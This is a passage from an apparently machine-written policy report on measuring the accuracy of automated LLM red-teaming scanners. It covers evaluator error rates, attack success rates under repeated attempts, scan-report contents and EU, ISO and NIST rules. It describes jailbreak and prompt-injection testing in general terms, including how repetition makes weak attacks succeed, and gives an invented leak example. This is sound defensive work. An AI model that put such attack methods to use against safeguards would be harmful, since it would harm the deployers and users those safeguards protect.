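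Rules of this type set a pass mark for the provider's model or service but no minimum accuracy for the evaluator that measures it, so the limit they place on the model depends on how accurate the evaluator is. Suppose a rule required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden requests, and a provider's model refuses 90%. If the provider's evaluator overlooks half of the unsafe answers and makes no other mistakes, it will report a refusal rate of 95%, and the model will pass.

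The numbers that do apply to tools come from researchers and developers. Garak's developers set the F1 boundary of 0.8 for their own product. Erez and colleagues describe their 5% limit on disagreement between evaluators as a trigger for closer checks, not a boundary for decisions. Two evaluators could also stay within the limit by making the same mistakes.

### Choosing a rule

A single accuracy threshold for the whole scanner would be the simplest rule but probably the worst, because accuracy can vary widely between attack categories. In the second Fujitsu study, the Grok judge agreed with the verifier 89% of the time on average but only 60% of the time on attacks about controversial topics. An overall threshold of 85% would have qualified it for those attacks too. The same threshold would have failed Garak's default evaluators, which averaged 72%, even in the category where they agreed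 with the verifier every time. A maker could also raise its scanner's average by adding categories that are easy to judge.

Setting a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity for each category would fix this and stay close to what Brokman and colleagues had in mind. The tester should compare the lower end of each confidence interval with the minimum, so that a maker can't benefit from submitting a small test set. Responses that the evaluator fails to label should count against it. The standard would also have to define the categories itself, because a maker could otherwise merge a difficult type of attack with several easy ones.

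The main objection to fixed thresholds is that any number suits some uses better than others. If both rates had to reach 95%, very few current evaluators would probably qualify for attacks that need interpretation. Microsoft's refusal check and its direct judge each fall below 80% on at least one rate. With a threshold of 80%, some scanners would qualify even though most of their reports on a well-defended target would be false alarms.

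Graded levels would let the user of a scan choose how accurate the scanner must be. The lowest level could require a demonstrated sensitivity and specificity above 80%, the next above 90% and the highest above 95%. If no mistakes were allowed, testing for these levels would require at least 14, 29 and 59 successful attacks per category, and as many failed ones, so makers could begin with small tests and add evidence later. A developer might accept the lowest level for daily checks in which somebody reads every hit, while a regulator might insist on the highest for an audit. However, buyers might treat a level as a general mark of quality and forget that it applies to only one category and one version of the scanner.

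A standard could instead require makers to publish their scanners' error rates and set no pass mark. This would be quick to introduce and would let statisticians correct a reported rate. Fiedler similarly advises researchers who use LLM judges to publish sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with confidence intervals, say whether the error rates come from the same model, and make weaker claims when the figures are poor. But this approach depends on readers knowing how to use the numbers. A buyer who sees a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 92% may well conclude that the scanner is good, and nothing would stop a company from choosing the scanner with the lowest sensitivity for its own audit.

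Graded levels for each category, with the error rates published beside them, seem the best of these options. The boundaries between levels are somewhat arbitrary, but a user who disagrees with them can still look at the rates. At first, no scanner would qualify for any level in some categories. A regulator should then ask for human review of those attacks rather than lower the boundary until a scanner passes.

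## What should a scan report have to state?

Success rates may not be comparable even if the scanner's evaluator never makes a mistake. The rate depends on which prompts the scanner sent, how many times it sent each one, how random the target's answers were, and whether the target was a bare model or an application with its own system prompt and filters. A reader can't tell from two percentages alone whether any of these differed.

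### How one target can have several success rates

As the leak from the hotel assistant showed, even a weak attack will probably succeed if a scanner repeats it often enough. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 20 attempts and more than 99% in 100. A scanner could correctly report any of these figures for the same target.

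*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a published comparison with this problem. The developers of the Generation Exploitation attack reported success on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

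According to the paper, a comparison of success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A better evaluator or a larger sample helps only with the second condition. To meet the first, the tester has to specify what counts as success and the attacker's goal, resources and access.

A reader can't fix a mismatch by putting a single-attempt success rate into the formula, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose two targets each have an average single-attempt rate of 5% across 100 prompts. On the first, every prompt works 5% of the time, while on the second, five prompts always work and the other 95 never do. After 20 attempts per prompt, about 64 prompts will have worked at least once on the first target, but only five on the second.

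*Comparison requires valid measurement* reports a similar effect in Llama 2. Raising the temperature left the single-attempt success rate at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But it gave more prompts a small chance of success, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

Stopping rules can distort a rate just as much. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts always work and the other 50 never do. A scanner that sends each prompt ten times will record 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 50%. A scanner that sends each prompt up to ten times but moves on after the first success will record 50 successes in 550 attempts, or 9%. If both reported the share of prompts that succeeded at least once, both would report 50%.

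The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the budgets of two attacks, DeepInception and Rewriting, reversed the ranking of attacks. The paper also warns that two attacks can get the same number of responses from the target but use very different amounts of computing, since one may call other models many times to prepare each prompt.

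Some prompts succeed without any attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that answering would clearly do so for only one. The whole set had a 31% success rate against Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, recommends reading every ASR beside the baseline rate of unsafe responses. An ASR of 40% is alarming if the baseline is 2%, but much less informative about the attack if the baseline is 35%.

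The baseline should get as many attempts as the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of the 160 prompts succeeded at least once when sent unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges.

Some of the 83% may be false alarms, because each repeated attempt is another chance for the evaluator to mistake a refusal for a success. If the evaluator has a specificity of 95% and its errors are independent, 20 attempts per prompt on a target that always refuses would produce at least one false "success" for about 64% of prompts.

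### A minimum list, with an invented example

A reporting standard can let testers choose their own prompts and number of attempts, as long as the report records those choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always judging outputs by the same criteria but allows more freedom in how testers obtain them. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompts to that model. The guide is about capability tests, but a determined attacker may also need to adapt prompts in this way.

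The table lists the minimum contents of a scan report. The last column shows an invented report on a hotel's booking assistant, which must not reveal its system prompt or promise refunds that the hotel's rules don't allow.

| Field | Why readers need it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target version and configuration | A new system prompt or filter can change the result even if the model stays the same | Assistant 4.1 on an open model, system prompt 12, temperature 0.7, output filter on, 5–6 October 2026 |
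| Scanner and probe versions | A new release may send different attacks | Scanner 3.2, probe set 9, fixed prompts only |
| Attempts and stopping rule | They determine what the success rate measures | 50 prompts per category, 10 single-message attempts each, no early stop |
| Evaluator and instructions | They define success | Leaks: search for a random marker. Refunds: a saved copy of an LLM judge, instructions attached |
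| Evaluator's measured errors by category | Readers can estimate how many successes are false or missing | Leaks: sensitivity 98%, no false alarms in 500 labelled failures. Refunds: sensitivity 88%, specificity 94% |
| Counts and rates | A rate of 6% could mean 3 of 50 or 300 of 5,000 | In the results table below |
| Uncertainty | A small difference may be due to chance | In the results table below |
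| Untested categories | Readers may mistake a missing category for a pass | Attacks hidden in documents, longer conversations, languages other than English |
| Human review | Serious findings shouldn't depend on the evaluator alone | One security engineer read all 70 reported successes and 50 reported failures |
| Stored transcripts | Other people can check the labels and recalculate the rates | All 1,000 attempts, kept for two years |
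| Tester's interests | The tester may benefit from a good or bad result | The hotel's own staff ran the scan with an unrelated company's scanner |

The results could look like this:

| | System prompt leaks | Forbidden refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes | 30 of 500 attempts (6%) | 40 of 500 attempts (8%) |
| Attempts the evaluator could not label | 0 | 10 |
| Prompts with at least one reported success | 6 of 50 (12%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
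| Successes the reviewer confirmed | 30 | 12 |
| Prompts with at least one confirmed success | 6 of 50 (12%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 6% to 24% | 10% to 31% |
| Plain requests with a confirmed success in 10 attempts | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

A summary could give the refund result as 8%, 54% or 18%, and all three correctly describe some count in the table. The 54% is high because the judge raised 28 false alarms, spread over many prompts. The 18% is the most useful figure, although the judge, with a sensitivity of 88%, probably missed one or two successes.

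Each prompt counts as one piece of evidence in the intervals. If the 30 leaks came from six prompts that each caused five leaks, the 6% rate has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would give about two points, which is too small because the ten attempts with each prompt share the same wording.

Counts for each prompt also allow fairer comparisons with other scans. If a prompt worked in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the chance that $k$ of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is

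$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a prompt worked twice in ten attempts, its estimated chance of working at least once in five attempts is 78%. Averaging this estimate over all the prompts gives a rate that can be compared with the rate from a scanner that made only five attempts per prompt. This measure is known as pass@k, from tests of whether a model can solve a coding problem in $k$ tries. It works only if $k$ is no larger than the number of attempts made per prompt and the scanner didn't stop early. For safety assessments, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends showing how the chance of at least one validated failure changes with the number of interactions.

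ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, supports many of the same fields. It recommends disclosing a judge model's prompt and version, how extensively people checked its labels, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. If a tester used Promptfoo to scan an OpenAI model, the report would have to disclose OpenAI's link to Promptfoo. The post also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

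*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a checklist under which test designers give the version of every component, specify whether they tested a model alone or a whole system, and acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks. The paper also recommends calling a result an "observed rate" and reserving "probability" for calibrated estimates. That is good advice for scanners. The hotel's 18% is the share of 50 chosen prompts that worked, and a real attacker's chance of success could be much higher or lower.

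### What official and industry guidance covers

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It does not seem to have issued a final version by late October, and the international guide from July still refers to the draft. FedScoop reports that the NIST centre responsible, then called CAISI, is now called CAISSI.

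The NIST AI 800-2 draft is voluntary and mainly covers how well models perform tasks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark tested. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also suggests reporting results for individual test items alongside the averages and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

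The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Two models can have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. The researchers therefore want reports to include the variation on each task and the worst outcomes.

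Scan reports need this information too, because a developer can easily check whether a repair stops an attack that always works, but if the attack works only occasionally, a clean result after the repair may be luck. Five runs are too few for security testing, since they would catch an attack that works 5% of the time in only 23% of cases. As in the test of an evaluator's sensitivity, a tester would need 59 clean results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 5% after the repair.

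Transcripts can reveal violations that final scores do not show. In Princeton University's simulated customer-service conversations, for example, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

None of this guidance was designed for scanners. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes red-team testing, even automated red-team testing, from its guide. Its advice to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample would apply equally well to scanners. NIST expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

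OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, one of two OWASP documents closer to the subject, helps buyers choose a testing company or tool. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good vendors can reproduce attacks that span several messages, have people verify serious findings, and keep logs that let testers replay an attack step by step. Claims of complete coverage are a warning sign. These criteria support the fields for human review, transcripts and untested categories, though the target may respond differently when the same messages are replayed.

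OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, lists reporting as one of the eight phases of a red-teaming exercise. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the reporting phase in July, when the draft was open for comment. The metrics for this phase included attack success rate, recall (another name for sensitivity), false-positive rate and pass@k. These cover both repetition and error, but NeuralTrust doesn't specify whether the error rates are for the evaluator or the target's own filters. A scan report should make this clear, because 95% recall could mean that the filters catch 95% of attacks or that the evaluator recognises 95% of successful ones.

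Many readers of scan reports won't be specialists. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that test results increasingly influence certification, legal compliance and insurance. An insurer may read only the first page, so that page should give the number of attempts and the untested categories beside the success rate.

### Formats that other programs can read

Makers of code analysers have already agreed on a common file format, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), which the industry body OASIS approved as a standard in 2020. A SARIF file identifies the tool and its version, lists the rules the tool applied, and gives each finding a rule, a message, a level such as "warning" or "error", and usually a file and line number. It can also store a fingerprint for each finding so that a program can recognise the same problem in the next scan. GitHub can display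 SARIF findings from many tools.

LLM scanners have their own formats. Garak's report is a text file with one record per line, covering the scan's settings, each attempt and the totals. PyRIT stores prompts, responses and scores in a database. Both keep much of the necessary information, but a program written for one can't read the other without conversion, which can introduce errors. For example, garak records each attempt twice, so a program that counted every attempt record would double the number of attempts.

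SARIF suits LLM scanners only partly. The "location" of a successful attack is a conversation rather than a line of code, and calculating an attack success rate requires a record of failed attacks too. SARIF lets tools record those as passes and add their own properties, but the common format helps little if one scanner calls a property "attempts" and another calls it "generations".

For each attempt, a shared format would have to add:

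- an identifier for the attacker's goal and the number of the attempt
- the conversation, including any tool calls
- the evaluator's label and any human label
- the reason the attempt ended, such as a success, a limit, an error or a blocked reply

For the scan as a whole, the report would also state the target's configuration and the evaluator's instructions and error rates by category. Anyone could then calculate the success rate per attempt or per prompt and see which attempts were never labelled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports its own experiments because the data from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

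It may be simplest to report confirmed findings in SARIF, which security teams' software already reads, and to keep the full record of attempts in a separate file. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming or limit innovation, so a shared format should fix the meaning of the basic fields and let scanner makers add others.

### Severity

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack can do. An agent that deletes a hotel's bookings in one attempt out of 200 is a bigger problem than a chatbot that writes a rude limerick in half of all attempts. Software security teams often rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers how an attacker could exploit a flaw and what damage would follow. However, it doesn't directly measure how often a prompt works when the target's answers vary.

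OWASP's vendor criteria include a warning to buyers about unexplained severity scores, according to Help Net Security. A scan report should at least name the scoring method and separately list the possible damage, the access an attacker needs and the observed success rate. Readers can then disagree with the overall score without repeating the scan. The report also shouldn't average severity over a whole scan, because hundreds of minor findings could hide one that would let an attacker empty a bank account.

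### Who should see the attacks

Publishing a scan's complete transcripts involves the same trade-off as publishing a test set: outsiders could check the labels, but attackers and developers could exploit the prompts. ISED recommends openness by default but would withhold dangerous datasets, details that help attackers, and a large part of any test set that developers might train on. It distinguishes three audiences, which could have the following access to a scan report:

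| Audience | Access |
|---|---|
| The public | Every field in the minimum list, results by category, and harmless sample prompts, but no stored transcripts |
| Regulators and other trusted bodies | The prompts and transcripts, under controls on storage and sharing |
| The target's developer | Full details of each working attack, as soon as possible |

Even the public part of a report can help an attacker decide where to start, because it shows which categories had high attack success rates and which weren't tested. But attackers can try every category themselves, while buyers usually can't, so leaving out this information would probably harm buyers more than attackers. A short delay in publishing is reasonable if the developer is fixing a serious weakness.

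ISED wants the evaluator's instructions to be clear to readers, who can't otherwise know what counted as a success. But if a regulator uses the same evaluator for every product, a developer could tune a model's answers to the published wording. The public report could give the definition of success and the measured error rates, while only the trusted bodies receive the exact instructions. This would make some results harder to reproduce.

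Fixing one product doesn't always make an attack safe to publish, since the same jailbreak may work on another company's model. The developer who receives the report may be unable to warn other developers without revealing the attack. A trusted body that sees reports on many products is better placed to warn them, provided it has the staff to read the reports.

Transcripts can also contain customers' names, passwords or company documents. Help Net Security reports that OWASP wants buyers to ask how long a vendor keeps this data, who can see it, and whether outside model providers receive it. The tester should replace personal details before sharing a transcript and mark each replacement, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake the edited text for the target's actual response.

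Restricted access also makes it easier to alter the record. A company could remove embarrassing attempts before an auditor asks for the transcripts. To prevent this, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the complete transcript file with the report. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The auditor can recalculate it to check that the file hasn't changed. A hash doesn't stop the company from running ten scans of the same version and reporting only the best, so the company would also have to declare any earlier scans of that version.

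## What do laws and formal standards require today, and who could require more?

The EU, the US and international standards bodies all have rules or drafts on testing AI systems, but none appears to set a minimum accuracy for scanners. Nearly every duty falls on the company that provides the system being tested. The provisions closest to an accuracy requirement affect scanners only indirectly, for example by requiring a valid test or "standardised" tools.

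### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into certain regulated products. A chatbot that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk. The hotel's booking assistant almost certainly wouldn't be, so Article 15 doesn't oblige its owner to test anything.

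The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is one such attempt, so a provider could offer a clean scan as evidence of compliance. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so the maker of the recruitment chatbot has to disclose how accurate the chatbot is. Article 15 does not require the maker to disclose how often the scanner was right about attacks.

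Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) authorities and similar bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It specifies measuring accuracy and robustness, so security would have to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics". A benchmark for scanners might qualify, but its use would be voluntary. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, aim to inform this work and to close a gap between the law's terminology and machine-learning research.

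Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

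Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if their providers substantially modify them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. Orrick attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards.

Article 55 is more relevant to scanners. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", and requires their providers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. A scanner is one such tool, but Article 55 doesn't specify what makes a tool standardised. A scanner could use a standard list of attacks and a standard file format, yet its evaluator could still miss half of the successful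 attacks. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, allows internal or independent external testing, so a provider can both choose the scanner and run it.

The July amendment did not postpone these duties. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The code of practice and what following it proves

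*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers that choose to sign can meet their duties under Article 55. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in a footnote that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what the tester thinks it measures, the result must hold outside the test, and another tester must be able to repeat it.

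This is probably the closest any EU text comes to a requirement for scanners. A provider would struggle to defend a scan as internally valid if the evaluator exaggerated the success rate as much as Microsoft's refusal check does. But a company and a regulator could easily disagree about how large an error the code allows, because internal validity is not a numerical standard.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside testers, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks. A company is exempt if its model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified testers after reasonable efforts. The testers need technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. They also get unusually deep access, including to the model version with the fewest safety measures. However, even expert testers may still rely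 on a scanner whose error rates nobody has measured.

Sources disagree on what a company gains by following the code. CSET says it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this presumption as a benefit of harmonised standards that the voluntary codes lack. The text of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, supports the Commission because it bases the presumption on harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal.

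Article 40 covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A harmonised standard could therefore define the "standardised tools" of Article 55, including how accurate they must be. But the standards now in preparation deal only with high-risk systems, according to the Commission's FAQ.

### The draft European security standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, *prEN 18282*, to support the security part of Article 15. The draft went to their national members for comment in May 2026, and publication is expected on 12 January 2027. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and includes a passage on threats to generative models. Its clause on testing has headings for adversarial testing, red teaming and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

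The same clause has a heading for acceptance criteria, but none for the accuracy of the test tools. The clause is about three pages long, so it is unlikely to contain detailed requirements for scanners. According to the introduction, security tools are not equally mature for every type of AI system. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

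Standards often make parts of other standards binding through "normative references", but the draft standard prEN 18282 has none. If another body published a standard for scanners, a provider could ignore it and still comply fully with prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC could add a reference later, which would be much easier for a regulator than writing a new standard.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its partner for electrical and electronic standards, are developing a series on testing AI. All the parts below are technical specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or full agreement isn't yet possible.

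| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 7 | Red teaming for all types of AI | Under development since April 2025 |
| 8 | Assessing generative systems that take and produce text | Under development, with a working group draft |

Part 2, published by ISO (2025), helps testers choose tests according to a system's risks. It covers data quality, model performance and test documentation. Its contents list has no heading for the accuracy of test tools. However, its definition of "ground truth" comes with a note that labels don't necessarily match the real world. Anyone defending the human labels in a scanner test could cite that note.

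Part 7 will cover how to plan a red-teaming exercise, identify the attacks and report the findings. ISO describes it as guidance for every type of AI system, so it will have to suit image classifiers as well as chatbots. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*).

Part 8 fits scanners best. The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, which excludes methods such as data poisoning. Its stated aims are consistent, reproducible assessments and comparable results. SmartCitiesWorld reports that, at an ISO/IEC meeting in April 2026, Singapore promoted the project as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI.

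The proposal also rules out specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes agreement easier but results harder to compare. Two testers could both follow Part 8 and get very different success rates because one tried each attack 10 times and the other 100. Part 8 could reduce this problem by requiring testers to report the number of attempts, even if it doesn't set that number.

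Part 8 may also exclude attacks on agents. It is about systems that turn text into text, but an agent can also move money or delete files. Attacks on agents are the ones whose success a program can check most reliably.

### Guidance and audits in the United States and elsewhere

The international network's guide excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses a request, and it also excludes agents. Some of its advice would still help when evaluating scanners, such as that testers should adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, and that they should keep the judge's logs as well as the target's.

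In the US, federal guidance is voluntary. In 2025, the Secretary of Commerce told NIST's AI centre to write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). One result is NIST's draft AI 800-2 on benchmark tests.

Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. It describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. An organisation decides what it wants to know, then combines "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on those questions. A scan with garak could presumably serve as one of the Tools. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with one-size-fits-all tests. A custom assessment suits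 a company studying its own product, but if two companies each design their own, their results usually won't be comparable.

NIST can also influence formal standards more directly by writing "zero drafts", which it submits to standards bodies as proposals. NIST says these drafts will probably change during formal standardisation. One concerns AI testing and could include a section on checking test tools.

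The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 also deal with outside audits. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

A rule about auditors determines who checks a system, but doesn't necessarily ensure that their tools work well. An auditor independent of the system's developer could still use a scanner that often mislabels responses. An audit requirement would improve scanners only if the law or the auditors' professional rules also covered the tools.

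### Routes to a requirement

A legislature could set a legal minimum for scanners. It would apply to everyone and be hard to ignore, but a number written into a law is slow to change. The law could instead let a regulator set and revise the number. Regulating the use of scans would also be better than regulating the publication of scanners. Anyone could then still release an experimental tool, but a company could use a scan as legal evidence only if the scanner had met the minimum.

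A harmonised standard under the AI Act would encourage companies to use tested scanners without requiring it. The Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard, and the EU publishes a reference to it. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company could still use an untested scanner, but it would have to prove compliance another way, so most would probably prefer to follow the standard.

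If the standards bodies don't produce the standards needed, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself. *Article 41* of the AI Act gives these the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They might be quicker for scanners, since work on a standard for general-purpose models has not begun.

Under a harmonised standard, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would still carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The same company would choose the scanner, run it and decide whether the result was good enough, a weakness that the standard's text can't easily fix. Orrick notes an exception created by the July amendment, under which the EU's AI Office will generally be responsible for conformity assessments of systems that it alone supervises, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office could therefore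 see scan reports from several large developers and would have good reason to want them to be comparable.

Requirements set through procurement could start sooner because they need no legislation. A government department buying a chatbot could require a scan report that gives the evaluator's measured error rates. Usually only large buyers can insist on this, but a supplier that has measured its scanner for one customer can give the figures to the rest at no extra cost. If every department wrote its own terms, though, suppliers would have to produce several slightly different reports.

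Accredited laboratories could do the testing under any of these arrangements. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires them to work impartially, use valid methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their results. It also requires measuring equipment, which can include software, to be accurate enough to give valid results. So an accredited laboratory that uses a scanner to test chatbots should already have evidence of the scanner's accuracy.

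That is the closest thing to an existing requirement for scanners, but it applies only to laboratories that seek accreditation for this kind of test. Accreditation doesn't supply a test method, so somebody first has to write and validate one, and an accreditation body needs assessors who understand it. If several laboratories test the same version of a scanner and get very different sensitivities, the method needs more work before anyone relies on it.

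Voluntary public comparison, such as the platform Brokman and colleagues propose, would be the easiest option to set up, but the makers of bad scanners could stay away. Customers can press them to take part, as some pressed makers of code analysers to join NIST's tests.

| Route | Who would pay | Who would test | Who would update the test | How approval would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Scanner makers or companies that rely on scans | The regulator or laboratories it names | The regulator, if the law allows | The regulator withdraws it |
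| Harmonised standard | Mostly the provider of the AI system | Often the provider | The standards bodies | A revised standard no longer accepts the scanner's results |
| Procurement terms | The supplier, and indirectly the buyer | Whoever the contract names | The buyer, in later contracts | The buyer rejects the scan |
| Accredited laboratory | Whoever orders the test | The laboratory | The owner of the test method | A certifier withdraws the certificate |
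| Public comparison | A public agency or sponsors | The organiser | The organiser | There is no approval, only newer results |

Most of the cost is in labelling. Testing sensitivity and specificity in 25 categories takes at least 2,950 labelled responses (calculated in an earlier section). If three people each spent two minutes on every response, labelling would take about 300 hours in total. Running an LLM judge on the finished set would cost less than $10 at the prices in the second Fujitsu study, though testing a whole scanner against live targets would cost more. It therefore makes sense to pay for the labels once, from public money or a levy on the companies that use scans as evidence, and let every scanner maker use them through a laboratory.

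Withdrawing approval requires someone to notice that a scanner has changed. The laboratory could catch unannounced updates to an LLM judge by running the scanner on a small secret sample every month. If the judge's labels changed noticeably, approval would lapse until a full retest. The scanner's maker should also be able to appeal, because the reference labels might be wrong.

The July amendment lets the AI Office recover its costs from a company it finds has broken the rules. A similar rule could work for scanners, with makers paying for extra tests only when they had misreported a change. Routine tests would need other funding.

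### When the scanner's owner also makes the target

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, NVIDIA maintains garak, Microsoft built PyRIT, and Meta built CyberSecEval. OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA also signed the White House accord, so an outside auditor appointed under it could examine OpenAI's models with OpenAI's scanner.

The conflict of interest is most direct for OpenAI and Meta, whose models are obvious targets for scanning. NVIDIA mainly sells the chips that other companies use to run models, so a scanner that made AI products in general look safe could help its sales. Microsoft makes models such as Phi-4 and sells access to other companies' models. Each company also has reason to want an accurate scanner, because it uses the results to find weaknesses in its own products before attackers do.

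An owner could gain an advantage without falsifying anything. Its model developers could see new attacks before the public release and train against them. The scanner's team could spend more time on attacks that the owner's models already resist. Information about a rival model's weaknesses may also pass through Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, when the rival scans its model using attacks from Promptfoo's servers. A contract can restrict access to that information, but an outsider can't easily check whether Promptfoo complies.

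The first Fujitsu study offers limited evidence on whether scanners favour their owners' models. The evaluators in Meta's CyberSecEval had their lowest error rates on Meta's LLaMA 3, in both code generation and jailbreaks. But garak's jailbreak evaluators also did best on LLaMA 3, and Meta doesn't own garak, so LLaMA's responses were probably just easier to judge. Favouritism would show up mainly as missed attacks, which the published figures don't separate from false alarms.

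A laboratory could test directly whether a scanner favours its owner's models. Suppose the scanner's evaluator misses 20% of successful attacks on those models and 10% on a competitor's. With about 200 successful attacks on each company's models, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it did, the laboratory would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a model whose style is hard to read.

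Independent ownership wouldn't remove the problem completely. Microsoft's published tests of PyRIT used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and the second Fujitsu study used one OpenAI model to verify labels for another. A scanner from a small independent company can rely on the same judge. Companies that sell scanning services also have a bias, since alarming results may bring them more work.

Open code helps with some of this. Anyone can read garak's rules, and both NVIDIA and Microsoft publish measurements of their tools, including unfavourable ones. For the rest, the simplest protection is to keep the maker from choosing the laboratory, seeing the secret test items or having the final word on disputed labels. Its staff could still help write the standard, because few other people know the tools as well, but they should declare their employer and not hold a majority on the committee.

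### The case against standardising now

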